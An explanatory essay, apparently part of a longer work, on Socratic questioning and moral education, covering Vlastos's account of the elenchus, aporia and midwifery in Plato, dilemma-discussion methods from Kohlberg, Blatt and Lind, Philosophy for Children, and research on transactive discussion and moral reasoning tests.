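# Socratic questioning as a support for moral reasoning, and whether language models can do it

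## What is Socratic questioning?

Socratic questioning means asking people questions to help them examine their own claims, reasons and assumptions, without supplying the answers. It is named after Socrates (469–399 BC), an Athenian who left no writings and whose conversations survive mainly in the dialogues of his follower Plato. In these dialogues, Socrates asks generals, seers and travelling teachers to define courage, piety or virtue. They answer confidently, but after further questions they usually can't give a definition. Teachers, therapists and law professors have since adopted the practice, and programmers have recently tried to get chatbots to do it.

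The term "Socratic questioning" now covers quite different practices. A law professor who corners a student with questions and a maths tutor who hints at the next step both claim to use it. Whether a machine could do it depends a lot on which practice is meant, so it helps to start with what Socrates does in Plato's dialogues.

### The elenchus

His usual form of cross-examination goes by the name *elenchus*, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". The standard modern account comes from the classicist Gregory Vlastos, whose 1983 article "The Socratic Elenchus" set the terms for nearly everyone who wrote on the subject afterwards. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of that scholarship, gives his reconstruction in five steps:

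1. The speaker asserts a claim, p, which Socrates thinks false.
2. Socrates gets the speaker to agree to some further claims, q and r.
3. He argues from q and r. He does not argue for them.
4. The speaker agrees that q and r together entail not-p.
5. Socrates declares that p is false and not-p true.

Plato's *Laches* (in English at the Perseus digital library) has a clear example of Socratic questioning. Two fathers want advice on raising their sons, and Socrates suggests to Laches, a general, that they should first say what courage is. Laches sees no difficulty and answers that a courageous man stays at his post and faces the enemy. Socrates points out that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that he was also asking about courage at sea, in illness and in public life. He asks what is the same in all these cases, and Laches offers "a certain endurance of the soul".

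That is p. Laches then agrees to Socrates' premises, that courage is among the noblest of things (q), and that endurance joined with folly is harmful and nothing harmful is noble (r). So some endurance is not courage, and p as it stands is false. Laches changes his definition to *wise* endurance, and Socrates tests it with examples. A man who keeps spending money because he knows he will profit is enduring wisely, but Laches wouldn't call him brave. A soldier who stands firm because he has worked out that help is coming is wiser than the enemy who stands firm against him, yet Laches thinks the enemy is braver. He also thinks people who dive into wells without any skill at diving are braver than those who have it. These answers imply that courage is foolish endurance, which Laches had just agreed was base, and he admits that their account can't be right.

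Nobody has told Laches what courage is, and he agreed to every premise. When he asks what else anyone could say, Socrates answers that there is nothing else, provided Laches thinks so. Socrates insists on this condition. In another dialogue, the sophist Protagoras offers to grant a point just to keep the discussion moving, and Socrates refuses. The philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds this surprising, since a set of statements is inconsistent whether or not anybody believes it. Vlastos's explanation was that Socrates was examining both a thesis about how people ought to live and the life of the person defending it, whereas a debating exercise would examine only the thesis.

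### What a contradiction proves

Step 5 has a gap. If p, q and r can't all be true, at least one of them must be false, but the argument doesn't show which. Laches could have kept "wise endurance" and decided that the unskilled diver is foolish, not brave. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". Sally Haslanger's MIT teaching notes, *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus*, give an everyday example. Suppose someone believes that Jones is the best chess player in town, that the best player always wins, and that Jones lost to Smith last night. They must give up one of these beliefs. Most people would give up the belief that the best player always wins, but they could also decide that Jones isn't the best player, or doubt the report about last night.

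Vlastos thought Socrates had an answer, built on two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent with one another.

If Socrates held even one false moral belief, then by A he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which B rules out, so all his moral beliefs are true (C). He accepts q and r himself, so they are true and p must be false. If Laches had tried to escape by dropping q, Socrates would have found other beliefs of his that contradict p. Vlastos replied that Socrates had reason to believe A and B from experience, since he had argued with a great many people and it had always worked out that way.

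Richard Kraut criticized this in the same volume. He wrote that Socrates has only so many arguments, and that it would be astonishingly arrogant of him to think he could always produce another one however often his opponent changed the premises. He also objected that A doesn't help someone who can't already tell true moral beliefs from false ones. Kraut saw no special problem here, because every argument starts from premises that it does not prove, and Socrates picks ones that look compelling. Vlastos conceded much of this. He agreed that the evidence for A comes from one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, and that in the earlier ones Socrates relies on premises so reasonable, and so firmly held by the other person, that the person is unlikely to withdraw them.

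Hugh Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, instead drops step 5. On Benson's reading, Socrates requires only that the other person believe the premises, and he requires the same of p. He therefore has no grounds for ranking q and r above p, and can conclude only that p, q and r are not all true. This shows that the other person does not know what he claimed to know, because someone with knowledge would not contradict himself.

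Benson's argument seems to give a bit too little weight to psychology. Laches is clearly more sure that courage is noble than that it is endurance, and people do weigh their beliefs this way when they have to choose between them. But Benson's version is a much safer guide to what a questioner is entitled to announce. A teacher or chatbot that has led someone to a contradiction about abortion or loyalty has shown that something in that person's views must change. Saying which view should change requires a further argument, which goes beyond questioning.

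### Perplexity and midwifery

People questioned this way tend to end up in *aporia*, the puzzlement of finding that they cannot defend what they thought they knew. The Greek word means having no way through. In the *Meno*, also on Perseus, the young aristocrat Meno complains that Socrates is like the torpedo fish, which numbs whatever touches it. Meno has given many speeches about virtue, and thought them very good, but now he can't say what virtue is. Socrates replies that he is like the fish only if the fish is numb too, because he doesn't know the answer either.

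Not everyone Socrates questions comes to accept that they are ignorant. In W.R.M. Lamb's translation in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1924), Laches is vexed that he can't put his thoughts into words, but he still feels that he knows what courage is and that it has merely escaped him. Benson counts 34 people whom Socrates talks to in these dialogues, of whom 21 have some claim to wisdom that he goes on to examine. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept their ignorance. Others change their answer, hand over to a friend, or, like Euthyphro, leave. The conversation continues after the admission in only two of the seven cases. The dialogues are literature, so it is a little unfair to read them as a record of teaching results, but on that reading Socrates, who invented the method, succeeded with only one in three.

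In most of the early dialogues, perplexity serves to clear away false confidence, on the theory that nobody looks for what they think they already have. Plato's *Theaetetus* adds *maieutics*, the midwife's art, which is questioning that helps a person bring out and test a view of their own. Socrates tells a gifted young mathematician that he practises his mother's trade, midwifery. In Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation, he says that he is barren of wisdom himself, and that those who improve in his company have learned nothing from him but have found "many fair things" in themselves and brought them forth. The testing is essential. Socrates says his greatest skill is telling a genuine idea from a mere image of one, whereas ordinary midwives never have to decide whether a baby is real.

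The classicist M. F. Burnyeat (2012), in *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, argues that Plato, not the historical Socrates, invented the image of Socrates as a midwife, and that readers have missed how modest it is. The questioning may not lead to the right answer, since some minds have nothing to deliver and others deliver what Plato calls a wind-egg, an idea with no life in it. On Burnyeat's reading, aporia has a different value here than in the early dialogues, because it is now a sign that a person has a thought they can't yet express. The questioning changes too. When Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is perception, Socrates spends a long stretch of the dialogue working out with him what the suggestion commits him to, whereas in the early dialogues he would have gone straight to refuting it. Burnyeat argues that people don't fully know what their own opinion is until they have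 done this. Someone may say that knowledge is perception and find, on seeing what follows from it, that they never believed it.

### Open and guided questions

Socrates sometimes knows the answer to the question he is asking. To show Meno that learning is a kind of remembering, he calls over a slave boy and draws a square in the sand, two feet on each side, with an area of four square feet. He asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but when Socrates has him count, the area comes to sixteen. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine. When the boy admits that he doesn't know, Socrates asks Meno whether making him doubt has done him any harm.

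Up to this point the boy has been refuting himself by counting, but the side he needs is √8 feet, roughly 2.83, which he was never going to find by trying whole numbers. In Lamb's 1924 translation of Plato's *Meno*, Socrates himself introduces the line from corner to corner that cuts each small square in two. He asks the boy how large the new figure is, the boy says he doesn't understand, and Socrates breaks the problem into steps so small (how many halves in here? how many in there?) that the boy can hardly go wrong. Then he tells Meno that the opinions were all the boy's own. The essay *Gregory Vlastos’ Socrates and Nietzsche’s Critique of Metaphysics* points out that exposing contradictions in wrong answers would never have produced the diagonal.

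Socratic questioning can be open or guided. In open inquiry, the questioner doesn't know where the other person will end up, or at least doesn't try to settle it. In guided questioning, the questioner already has an answer and leads the other person toward it. This is acceptable in geometry, where the person can check the answer. In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates leads a boy to use a square's diagonal to double its area, and the boy can confirm the result by counting. On a moral question the person has no such check, so a series of small, easy, well-chosen questions may lead them to the questioner's opinion while they believe it is their own.

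Educational software mostly uses questions to guide students to a right answer, since most school exercises have one. In *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI*, Ben Degen (2025) adopts an existing definition in which the teacher "leads" the student to "certain answers or understandings". His software tutor is meant to help trainee biology teachers write better research questions. Degen picks the topic and supplies a background text, the student drafts a question, and the tutor helps refine it using a template of what a precise research question contains.

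Degen's account of building it covers two common ways of making a language model behave as a questioner. A *language model* is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. It alters the model itself, so the change carries over from one conversation to the next. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. It leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who can write plain sentences can edit it in a minute. Degen first tried fine-tuning a small open model and found the results disappointing, which he thought was because he had too few example dialogues. He then wrote instructions for a larger commercial model.

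### Kinds of question

For guidance on what a beginner should ask, most people turn to Richard Paul's 1990 list of six types of Socratic questions, which Degen reprints. The examples below apply the list to one moral claim, that parents should never read a teenager's private messages.

| Type | A question of that type |
|---|---|
| Clarification | What do you count as private? A diary? A group chat with forty people in it? |
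| Assumptions | You seem to assume that a child of thirteen has the same claim to privacy as an adult. Why? |
| Reasons and evidence | What harm does reading them do if the child never finds out? |
| Viewpoints | How do you think she will see it when she is thirty? |
| Implications and consequences | A father looks, and learns that a grown man is arranging to meet his daughter. Did he do wrong? |
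| The question itself | Are we asking what parents have a right to do, or what a good parent would do? |

*Questions for a Socratic Dialogue*, from the Foundation for Critical Thinking, reports that the six types of question have since grown to nine. A checklist in Richard Paul and Linda Elder's *The Thinker's Guide to the Art of Socratic Questioning* (2006) shows where the growth comes from. The questioner asks about purpose (are we trying to make a rule for all families, or to decide about yours?), key concepts (what is privacy *for*?) and inferences (how did you get from "she would be upset" to "it is wrong"?). Paul and Elder also suggest asking where a belief came from (did your own parents read your letters?).

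Two of Paul and Elder's rules matter more than their lists. The first is that the discussion leader only asks questions, and bases each one on the last answer. It is easy to read all nine types of question from a card without listening to the answers. The second is that the leader should establish early whether a question is a matter of taste, has a single correct answer, or requires reasoned judgment between conflicting views. Moral questions usually belong in the last group, and a class that treats them as matters of taste will have nothing left to examine.

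### A promise to a friend

In an invented example, Martin keeps the accounts of a small hospice. He tells his friend Ruth that he has taken about £30,000 from the hospice over two years, and asks her to tell nobody. She promises. A week later she tells a colleague, Ana, that a friend has told her something serious and she feels sick about it. But she says there is nothing to decide, because promises to friends must always be kept.

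Ana asks what Ruth means by "always". If Ruth had promised to help this friend move house and her son fell ill that morning, would she have to go? Ruth says of course not, because he'd let her off. So she means that a promise binds unless the friend releases her. Ana asks why a promise to a friend should bind so strongly. Ruth says it's because he trusted her, and he would never have told her otherwise.

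Then Ana asks her to suppose that the theft comes to light and the employer blames the wrong person, a junior clerk who is about to lose her job and face charges. One word from Ruth would clear her. May Ruth say nothing? No, Ruth says at once, you can't let an innocent person take the punishment. Could it come to that? She thinks about it and says that it could. And could she be bound to speak up and also bound to keep quiet? No, one of them would have to give way. Ruth has now accepted four things:

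- (p) A promise to a friend must be kept unless the friend releases you.
- (q) You must speak up when your word would save an innocent person from punishment.
- (r) Keeping a friend's secret can mean staying silent in exactly such a case.
- (s) Nobody is ever bound both to speak and to stay silent.

In the case described in r, q implies that Ruth must speak, and s implies that she is then not bound to stay silent. But Martin has not released her from her promise, so she need not keep a promise to a friend who has not released her. Therefore, if q, r and s are all true, p is false.

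Vlastos's Socrates would now declare p refuted, but Ana asks Ruth which of the four claims she is least sure of. Ruth could give up p and say that promises matter a great deal but can be outweighed. She could give up q and put her friend before the clerk. She could deny r and say that her promise never extended to letting someone else go to prison, so speaking would not break it. Or she could reject s and accept that she would wrong somebody whatever she did. Ruth likes the idea that the promise never went that far. Ana asks how she would tell how far it goes. If it doesn't cover the clerk, does it cover the people the money was meant for? Ruth says she doesn't know. She is now in aporia, because she has a decision to make and no longer has the rule she came in with.

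Ana has not shown that Ruth should report Martin. No clerk has been accused, and the fact that a promise need not *always* be kept does not mean that Ruth may break this one. She might well decide to stay silent for now and give Martin a month to confess and start paying the money back. If Ana had already made up her mind, she would have asked leading questions, such as "Don't dying people matter more than your friend's comfort?" or "Wouldn't you want to know, if it were your mother in there?"

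Ruth's case also illustrates three terms that people often confuse. Her *moral judgment* is her verdict on whether an act is right or wrong, here that it is right to say nothing. Her *moral reasoning* is the reasons she gives for that verdict (his trust, the clerk, what the promise covered) and how she weighs and connects them. *Moral reflection* is examining her own judgments and reasons and being ready to revise them. Ruth could reason far better and still keep the same judgment, or she could reverse it without reflection because Ana looked shocked. What she says to Martin the next time she sees him is an action, which is distinct from all three.

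### Does the modern version deserve the name?

In *Socrates Between Aporetics and Elenctics* (2025), Boris Vezjak argues that most of what schools call Socratic dialogue is Socratic only in a figurative sense. He criticizes philosophy for children, the movement that Matthew Lipman and Ann Sharp began in America, and "neo-Socratic dialogue", which goes back to the German philosopher Leonard Nelson. In his view, two features make a conversation Socratic, elenchus (refutation) and aporia (bafflement), and these modern versions have neither. The published rules for neo-Socratic groups ask participants to speak clearly, draw on their own experience and listen, and ask the leader to take no side and work toward real agreement. They don't require that anyone be refuted or left baffled.

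Vezjak does not blame teachers for the omission. Socratic refutation works partly through shame, and aporia leaves people knowing that they don't know, but not what to do next. A school, however, has to send pupils away with a skill or a conclusion. He thinks restoring the missing parts would probably disrupt the lesson. In the *Republic*, Plato's Socrates also warns that young people new to argument use it like puppies, tugging and tearing at whoever is nearest. Marjan Šimenc (2025) reaches the milder conclusion in *Socratic Method, the Violence of Questioning and Self-Knowledge in Teaching Philosophy* that Socratic questioning can act on students as a kind of violence and arouse their resistance, but can help them explore their own experience if they feel accepted by the teacher.

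Vezjak's case assumes that there was a definite Socratic method for the schools to lose, which many specialists doubt. David O'Connor, in *Does Socrates Have a Method*, reviews a volume of twelve essays on that question and reports that their joint answer is no; several argue that Socrates' ways of arguing are too varied. The claim that modern classrooms contain no elenchus is also too strong. Paul and Elder print a high-school lesson in which the teacher, Rodger Halstad, asks who should have been punished for the Holocaust. A student says that whoever took a life should lose theirs. Halstad asks about a corporal who obeyed because his family was under threat, then about the engineer on the train, then about people who only stood in the street and watched. The student would still punish the engineer, but he balks at punishing the bystanders and wavers over the people who typed the memos.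 A classmate then objects that you can't punish people who were protecting their families. Halstad never says who is right, though he does ask a leading question or two ("we all agree that somebody should have been punished, right?"), and the publishers presumably chose the lesson because it went well. But the student has had to test his own principle against cases he can't reconcile with it, much as Laches did.

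## How is questioning used to teach moral reasoning?

Halstad's lesson depended on a teacher who knew which case to bring up next. Since the 1920s, philosophers and psychologists have tried to write procedures that teachers less skilled at this can follow. In the four procedures below, the teacher starts from a story, a picture or an experience rather than a definition, and leaves the conclusion to the group. The procedures differ widely in how much else the teacher may say.

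### One stage up

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, studied moral reasoning by telling people stories in which every choice has a drawback. In the best-known story, a man named Heinz has a dying wife. A druggist sells the one drug that might save her for ten times what it costs to make, and Heinz can't raise the money. Should he steal the drug? Kohlberg was mainly interested in the reasoning behind people's answers, and he sorted that reasoning into six stages (Crain, 1985, *Theories of Development*). The remarks about Heinz here are invented.

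| Stage | What makes an act right | A remark about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | It avoids punishment | He shouldn't, he'd go to prison. |
| 2. Exchange | It serves your interests, or is a fair trade | He should, he'd be lonely without her. |
| 3. Good relationships | A good person would do it | What kind of husband would let her die? |
| 4. Social order | It keeps to the laws everyone relies on | If desperate people can steal, nobody is safe. |
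| 5. Social contract | It respects rights and the purposes of law | A law that protects a shelf of drugs over a life has lost its point. |
| 6. Universal principles | Anyone could accept it, whoever they turned out to be | The druggist would agree if he were the one dying. |

In Kohlberg's theory, people move through these stages in order, without skipping any, and most never get past the fourth. People at the same stage can judge Heinz's theft right or wrong, so a teacher who wants to raise students' stage doesn't have to care which verdict the class reaches.

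Kohlberg's theory has not held up well. Larry Nucci, a developmental psychologist, points out in *Recovering the role of reasoning in moral education* (2016) that even young children can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He thinks the top of Kohlberg's scale is a willingness to judge society's rules by moral standards, which most young adults could learn. But the classroom method depends only on the weaker idea that some reasons are better than others and that people can come to see this.

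Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt used Kohlberg's stories in classrooms around 1970. In a *dilemma discussion*, a group argues about a case where moral considerations conflict. In Blatt's version, the teacher tells the story, asks what the character should do and why, and has the pupils answer one another. The teacher also identifies the stage of their reasoning and offers an argument from one stage higher, a practice known as the "plus-one convention". If the class says that Heinz should steal the drug because he'd be lonely without his wife, the teacher might ask what a good husband owes his wife. The teacher should not appeal to the social contract, which these pupils wouldn't follow, or announce which verdict is right.

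Kohlberg knew how easily teachers pass on values without meaning to. His son, then in second grade, told him that the bad boys were the ones who didn't put their books back and got yelled at. Blatt's procedure only partly avoids this. The teacher has no verdict in mind about what to do, but prepares the next argument in advance and so still guides the students' reasons.

Blatt's method is also demanding for teachers. Lind (2019), in *Discussion Theater*, objects that they must master the stage theory and work out each pupil's stage, which normally takes a long interview. He adds that supplying pupils with arguments is an odd way to teach them to think for themselves. Kohlberg found that the method worked when ordinary teachers used it, but when he went back a year later, none of them were still using it.

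The plus-one argument may not be necessary. Lind cites a 1983 experiment by Lawrence Walker in which plain counter-arguments worked as well. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) describes an experiment with undergraduates that suggests a full stage is too big a step. Thirty-one pairs of students held five 45-minute discussions each, with no experimenter in the room. On a scale from 100 (pure stage 1) to 500 (pure stage 5), students whose partner was a third of a stage above them gained about 30 points. Those with a partner two-thirds to a full stage above gained 13, those with an equal gained 11, and students who had no discussions gained 7. Berkowitz's explanation is that people absorb a new argument more easily when it overlaps with what they already think.

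### A teacher who stays out of it

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz, also used dilemmas, but the teacher took no part in the discussion. In one story from his book *How to teach moral competence*, Private Snyder is guarding an ammunition camp in an enemy country late at night. Somebody leaves a building, runs for the fence and doesn't stop when Snyder calls out. The runner could be an enemy stealing ammunition or a comrade stealing whisky. Snyder fires into the air. A group of German officers had just told Lind that their profession left no room for discussion, but when he told them this story, they immediately began arguing about it.

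A session of the Konstanz method lasts about 90 minutes and covers one story. In Schirrmacher's (2023) timetable, the story takes the first 15 minutes. Participants think in silence about whether Snyder faced a difficult problem and what it was, and then compare their answers, because people often find different dilemmas in the same story, or none. They vote on whether he did the right thing, and the two camps sit facing each other. Each camp collects its reasons in groups of three or four.

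Then everyone argues for about forty minutes under two rules. Participants may say anything they like as long as they don't judge a person, and each speaker chooses the next one from the other camp, so the two sides alternate. Afterward, each side picks the best argument it heard from the other for an "Argument Oscar". Participants then vote again and say whether they learned anything.

The teacher gives no opinion and doesn't chair the discussion. She sits where everyone can see her, listens, and steps in only to remind people of the rules. This takes some courage. Lind once told a class of doctoral students about a burned woman who needed a skin graft from a corpse, and a fifty-year-old priest said that even discussing it was a sin. During the long silence that followed, Lind said nothing, because using his authority to restart the discussion would have meant that he didn't trust the participants'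 reason. Another student asked the priest to suppose that the patient was his mother. He answered that his mother would never agree to be saved by sinning, and there was another silence. Eventually the others drew him into the discussion, though he never changed his mind.

The characters in the stories are always fictional. In *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*, Lind compares the stories to a vaccine because they should stir up real moral emotions, but not so strongly that people stop learning. For the same reason, he alternates supportive and challenging phases about every ten minutes. Lind invented the method, registered it as a trademark and allows only certified teachers to use it, so his report that no teacher has ever had to enforce the rule against judging people may be slightly optimistic.

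### Letting pupils choose the question

In Philosophy for Children, pupils write the question themselves. Matthew Lipman wanted the class to become a "community of enquiry", a group that examines a question together. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, describe the ten-stage version that the British charity SAPERE teaches.

The class sits in a circle and agrees on how to behave (stage 1). The teacher presents something puzzling, such as a picture book, a film clip or a newspaper article (2). The children think about it in silence for a minute, then talk in pairs (3). Small groups each write a question that needs reasoned judgment to answer (4) and explain it to the others (5). The class votes on which question to discuss (6). The children share their first thoughts (7), then build on, question or dispute one another's views, always giving a reason (8). Each child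 has a last word, which nobody may contradict (9), and the class reviews how the discussion went (10).

If the children choose "Is it fair to punish everyone for what one person did?", the teacher may ask whether they mean it is *never* fair or usually unfair, whether it would matter if the others had known, and whether anyone can think of a case where it would be right. Questions like these, about how often a claim holds, what it assumes and what examples there are, work for most topics. The teacher also stops confident children from dominating, and shows by example that people can drop an opinion when they hear a good argument against it. Steering the class toward the teacher's favourite question spoils stages 4 to 6.

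Unlike Lind's method, this one doesn't divide the class into camps, and much of the discussion is about non-moral topics, such as truth or beauty. Gorard and colleagues also note that teachers can spread the stages over several lessons, and often have the class choose a question in one lesson and discuss it in the next.

### A frozen bank account

Nelson's neo-Socratic dialogue dates from the 1920s, and Gustav Heckmann later refined it in university seminars. Participants start from something that really happened to one of them and work toward a principle they can all accept. In a later version by the Dutch philosopher Jos Kessels, the group instead tries to work out a good response to that particular situation, and participants treat lasting disagreement as something to learn from.

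*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes one such session at a bank in the Netherlands. Over two and a half hours, a professional facilitator led four data scientists, two legal specialists and a compliance and ethics expert through five phases. All seven participants had worked on or with AI systems for monitoring transactions.

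1. *The question.* The group settled on "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" They chose "want" over "can" to keep the discussion from turning into one about law or engineering.
2. *The experience.* Each person described a real occasion when they hadn't known what to do, and the group voted for one. A legal specialist had once taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. She had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required him or her (the account doesn't say which) to tell the customer that the freeze was terrorism-related and put her through to the anti-terrorism department. The customer's explanation sounded plausible, but a manager confirmed the order. The specialist learned only later that she had done nothing wrong. The others then asked what had happened, moving from facts to feelings, until they found the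 "hot spot", the moment when the conflict was sharpest.
3. *Changing places.* Everyone answered three questions about that moment: what would I feel, what would I think, and what would I do? One data scientist would have supported the investigation and not felt so bad about it. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it.
4. *Rules.* Participants turned their views into general judgments, which often clashed. Some trusted machines to be more consistent, while others found a human mistake easier to accept than a machine's.
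5. *The essence.* The group arrived at a duty to protect human dignity.

In the second phase, people kept trying to give advice or slip their opinions into questions that began "Don't you think that...?" The facilitator interrupted them or made them rephrase. Even adults who have volunteered to keep their own opinions out of their questions evidently find it difficult.

Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated justice, care, honesty and other virtues, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They had a note-taker's minutes of one session, with no measurement before or after and no comparison group. Participants hadn't spoken of virtues, and the researchers inferred the virtues from the minutes later. The study is more useful as a record of what people do in such a dialogue. In this one, seven colleagues found out that they disagreed about something they worked on every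 day.

### Why it should work

Most of these methods rest on some version of *cognitive conflict*, an idea from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. People move to a new way of reasoning when the old one fails on a problem they are trying to solve. Berkowitz distinguishes two accounts of how this happens. According to Elliot Turiel, people's present reasoning breaks down because of its own flaws, and they build better reasoning from what remains. James Rest thought that people can understand and prefer arguments slightly better than any they could produce themselves, and that the conflict is between those arguments and their own. The elenchus should be enough if Turiel is right, but if Rest is right, asking questions is not enough, because somebody also has to supply the better argument.

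The conflict is hard to observe. In a pilot study, Berkowitz recorded seven pairs of students discussing a dilemma and searched the transcripts for confusion, contradiction and inconsistency. These made up about four percent of what the students said. The students may not have been puzzled, or they may have been puzzled without showing it. Either way, a questioner who looks for visible *aporia* before moving on may have to wait a long time.

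Having to state reasons aloud may also help. Lind reports that some people can't at first tell an opinion from an argument. One of them, asked to weigh the arguments on both sides after giving an opinion, protested, "Why should I repeat myself". But when a journalist asked a ten-year-old in one of his sessions whether dealing with arguments against her opinion had been a waste of time, she said no, because it had made her check whether her own arguments were right.

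Berkowitz and his colleague John Gibbs looked for the answer in how people respond to each other's reasoning. They called the useful responses *transacts*, a term adapted from the philosopher John Dewey. A transact works on another speaker's reasoning, for example by extending it, challenging it or asking for its justification. "I see what you mean" doesn't count, because it doesn't show that the speaker understood. Berkowitz and Gibbs list eighteen kinds, which either *elicit*, *restate* or *rework* reasoning. In these invented examples, the speaker thinks Heinz should obey the law, and the partner thinks he should steal to save a life.

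| Whose reasoning | Transact | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's | Feedback request | Elicits | Do you see why the law matters to me here? |
| | Clarification | Reworks | I don't mean all laws are good, only that he can't pick and choose. |
| | Competitive clarification | Reworks | I never said that property matters more than she does. |
| | Refinement | Reworks | All right, he may steal, but only after trying everything else. |
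| Partner's | Paraphrase | Restates, elicits | So her life outweighs the druggist's rights? |
| | Justification request | Elicits | Why does her life come first? |
| | Completion | Restates, reworks | ...and a drug on a shelf isn't saving anybody. |
| | Extension | Reworks | Would he have to steal it for a stranger too? |
| | Competitive paraphrase | Restates, reworks | So anyone desperate enough may rob a shop. |
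| | Contradiction | Reworks | You said stealing is always wrong, and now he may steal. |
| | Reasoning critique | Reworks | You're assuming that the drug works. |
| | Competitive extension | Reworks | May he kill the druggist, if that's the only way? |
| | Counter-consideration | Reworks | Without that money there may be no drug for the next patient. |
| Both | Juxtaposition | Restates | You put life first and I put the law first. |
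| | Common ground | Reworks | We both want laws that protect people, so let's have an exception for emergencies. |
| | Shared paraphrase | Restates | So we agree that he should pay it back. |
| | Competitive juxtaposition | Restates | She does matter more than money, but it's still theft. |
| | Comparative critique | Reworks | Your view forgets the next patient, and mine doesn't. |

Asking only "Why?" may elicit a claim worth examining, but it doesn't examine the claim. One of the recorded students went further and tested his partner's claim that if Heinz believed he was doing the best thing, it wasn't morally wrong. The student asked whether it would then be right to climb Science Hall and shoot everyone wearing a hat, provided you thought *that* was best. In another pair, discussing whether a plantation owner should help a runaway slave, one student mentioned the risk to the owner's family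 and the other said that slavery was rotten, but neither responded to the other's point.

Berkowitz and Gibbs compared a pair whose reasoning had developed over the five discussions with a pair whose reasoning hadn't. Without knowing which was which, they scored 32 percent of the first pair's moves as transacts and 6 percent of the second's. They could also tell developing pairs from the rest in two slightly larger sets of transcripts. These results are encouraging, but they had built the categories from transcripts of the same study, and students who were about to develop anyway may have argued better. Early results also suggested that restating a partner's view does little for development, but ordinary training in peer counselling increased only that kind of transact.

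### Do the reasons come too late?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt objects that most moral verdicts come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards, much as a lawyer looks for arguments to defend a client. In his best-known interviews, people heard about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and no ill effects. Most condemned it. When they offered reasons, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled them out, and many ended by saying that they couldn't explain it but it was still wrong. Socrates might have counted admitting this as progress, but Haidt takes it to suggest that the verdict never depended on the reasons, so refuting them couldn't be expected to change it.

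According to Nucci, Haidt concludes that trying to make students open-minded is basically a waste of time, and that they would gain more from practising debates and persuasive essays. Nucci replies that Haidt has left himself an "escape clause", because he accepts that groups somehow reach new positions while individuals keep their existing views. But a group can't change its mind unless some of its members do. Haidt's original 2001 model allows for this, since he held that other people's arguments can trigger new intuitions, though he thought private reflection rarely does. His objection is therefore much stronger against private moral reflection than against class discussion among students who disagree.

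In an example Lind describes, he and his colleagues asked a class of eleventh-graders whether it is permissible to torture a suspected terrorist to learn his group's plans. Nearly all of them immediately said yes. Then they had time to think and to argue with people who disagreed, considering questions such as how sure you must be that the suspect knows anything and whether people tell the truth under torture. Although no teacher intervened, by the end a fair number of those who had voted for torture wanted to forbid it without exception.

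This shows that people can change their verdicts, but not that reasons persuaded them, since nobody ruled out ordinary pressure from classmates. It is also unusual, as Lind says that people in his normal sessions rarely change their vote and instead report being less sure of their judgment or having better grounds for it. Haidt is probably right about people's first answers, but the case for dilemma discussion depends on what happens in the following hour, and counting changed votes is not enough to measure that.

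### What a single questioner may lack

Each method uses more than questions. Blatt's teacher relies on a class whose members reason at different levels. In Lind's sessions, the opposing arguments come from people who believe them, and he thinks arguments from an authority do nothing for moral development. A single questioner can raise the other side's objections but can't replace thirty classmates, half of whom voted the other way. A strict Socratic questioner also can't use all eighteen transacts, because some of them compare or combine two positions, which would require the questioner to put forward a position too.

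Questioning also takes time. Lind allows ninety minutes for one story because Blatt's format, with three or more stories in 45 minutes, left too little time to think. The bankers needed two and a half hours for one phone call. A private questioner might have no time limit, but the person answering can leave whenever the conversation gets uncomfortable, as Euthyphro did.

Trust also matters, and it depends on who is asking the questions. In *Talking Good* (1991), Berkowitz reports research by Ann Kruger in which young girls argued more openly and assertively with other children than with their mothers. The most productive discussions among peers were competitive, with each side trying to win, while in families moral development was associated with encouragement and a lot of listening. A challenge that would be useful from a friend may therefore do harm when it comes from someone with authority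 over the person being questioned. Wilders and colleagues suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions for a similar reason.

The bank employees also had a facilitator who wasn't there to argue about fraud detection and could stop anyone who asked a leading question. When one person asks all the questions, nobody else is there to notice if they are leading.

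## Does it improve moral reasoning when people ask the questions?

Researchers have been testing moral discussion on students since about 1970, and on average it modestly raises their moral reasoning scores. Few studies have tested questioning by itself. In most, students also read something, argue with classmates and hear better arguments than their own, so it's unclear how much of any gain comes from the questions. The meaning of a gain also depends on the test, because each of the usual tests measures a different part of good moral reasoning.

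### Scoring a reason

Kohlberg used an interview in which the interviewer keeps asking why and a trained scorer matches the answers to the stages. This is slow, and it favours people who are good at talking. Someone may understand why Heinz differs from an ordinary burglar but fail to explain it in words a scorer can use.

The psychologist James Rest designed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s as a quicker alternative. *Gains in Moral Reasoning Through Two Discussion Methods* (Swartzendruber, 1978) reprints the test's version of the Heinz story. Test-takers first say whether Heinz should steal the drug. They then rate the importance of twelve considerations, such as whether the community's laws will be upheld, whether stealing would bring about more total good for society, and whether Heinz is a professional wrestler. Another, whether "the essence of living is more encompassing than the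 termination of dying", is meaningless and was included to catch people who choose whatever sounds profound. Finally, test-takers rank the four most important considerations.

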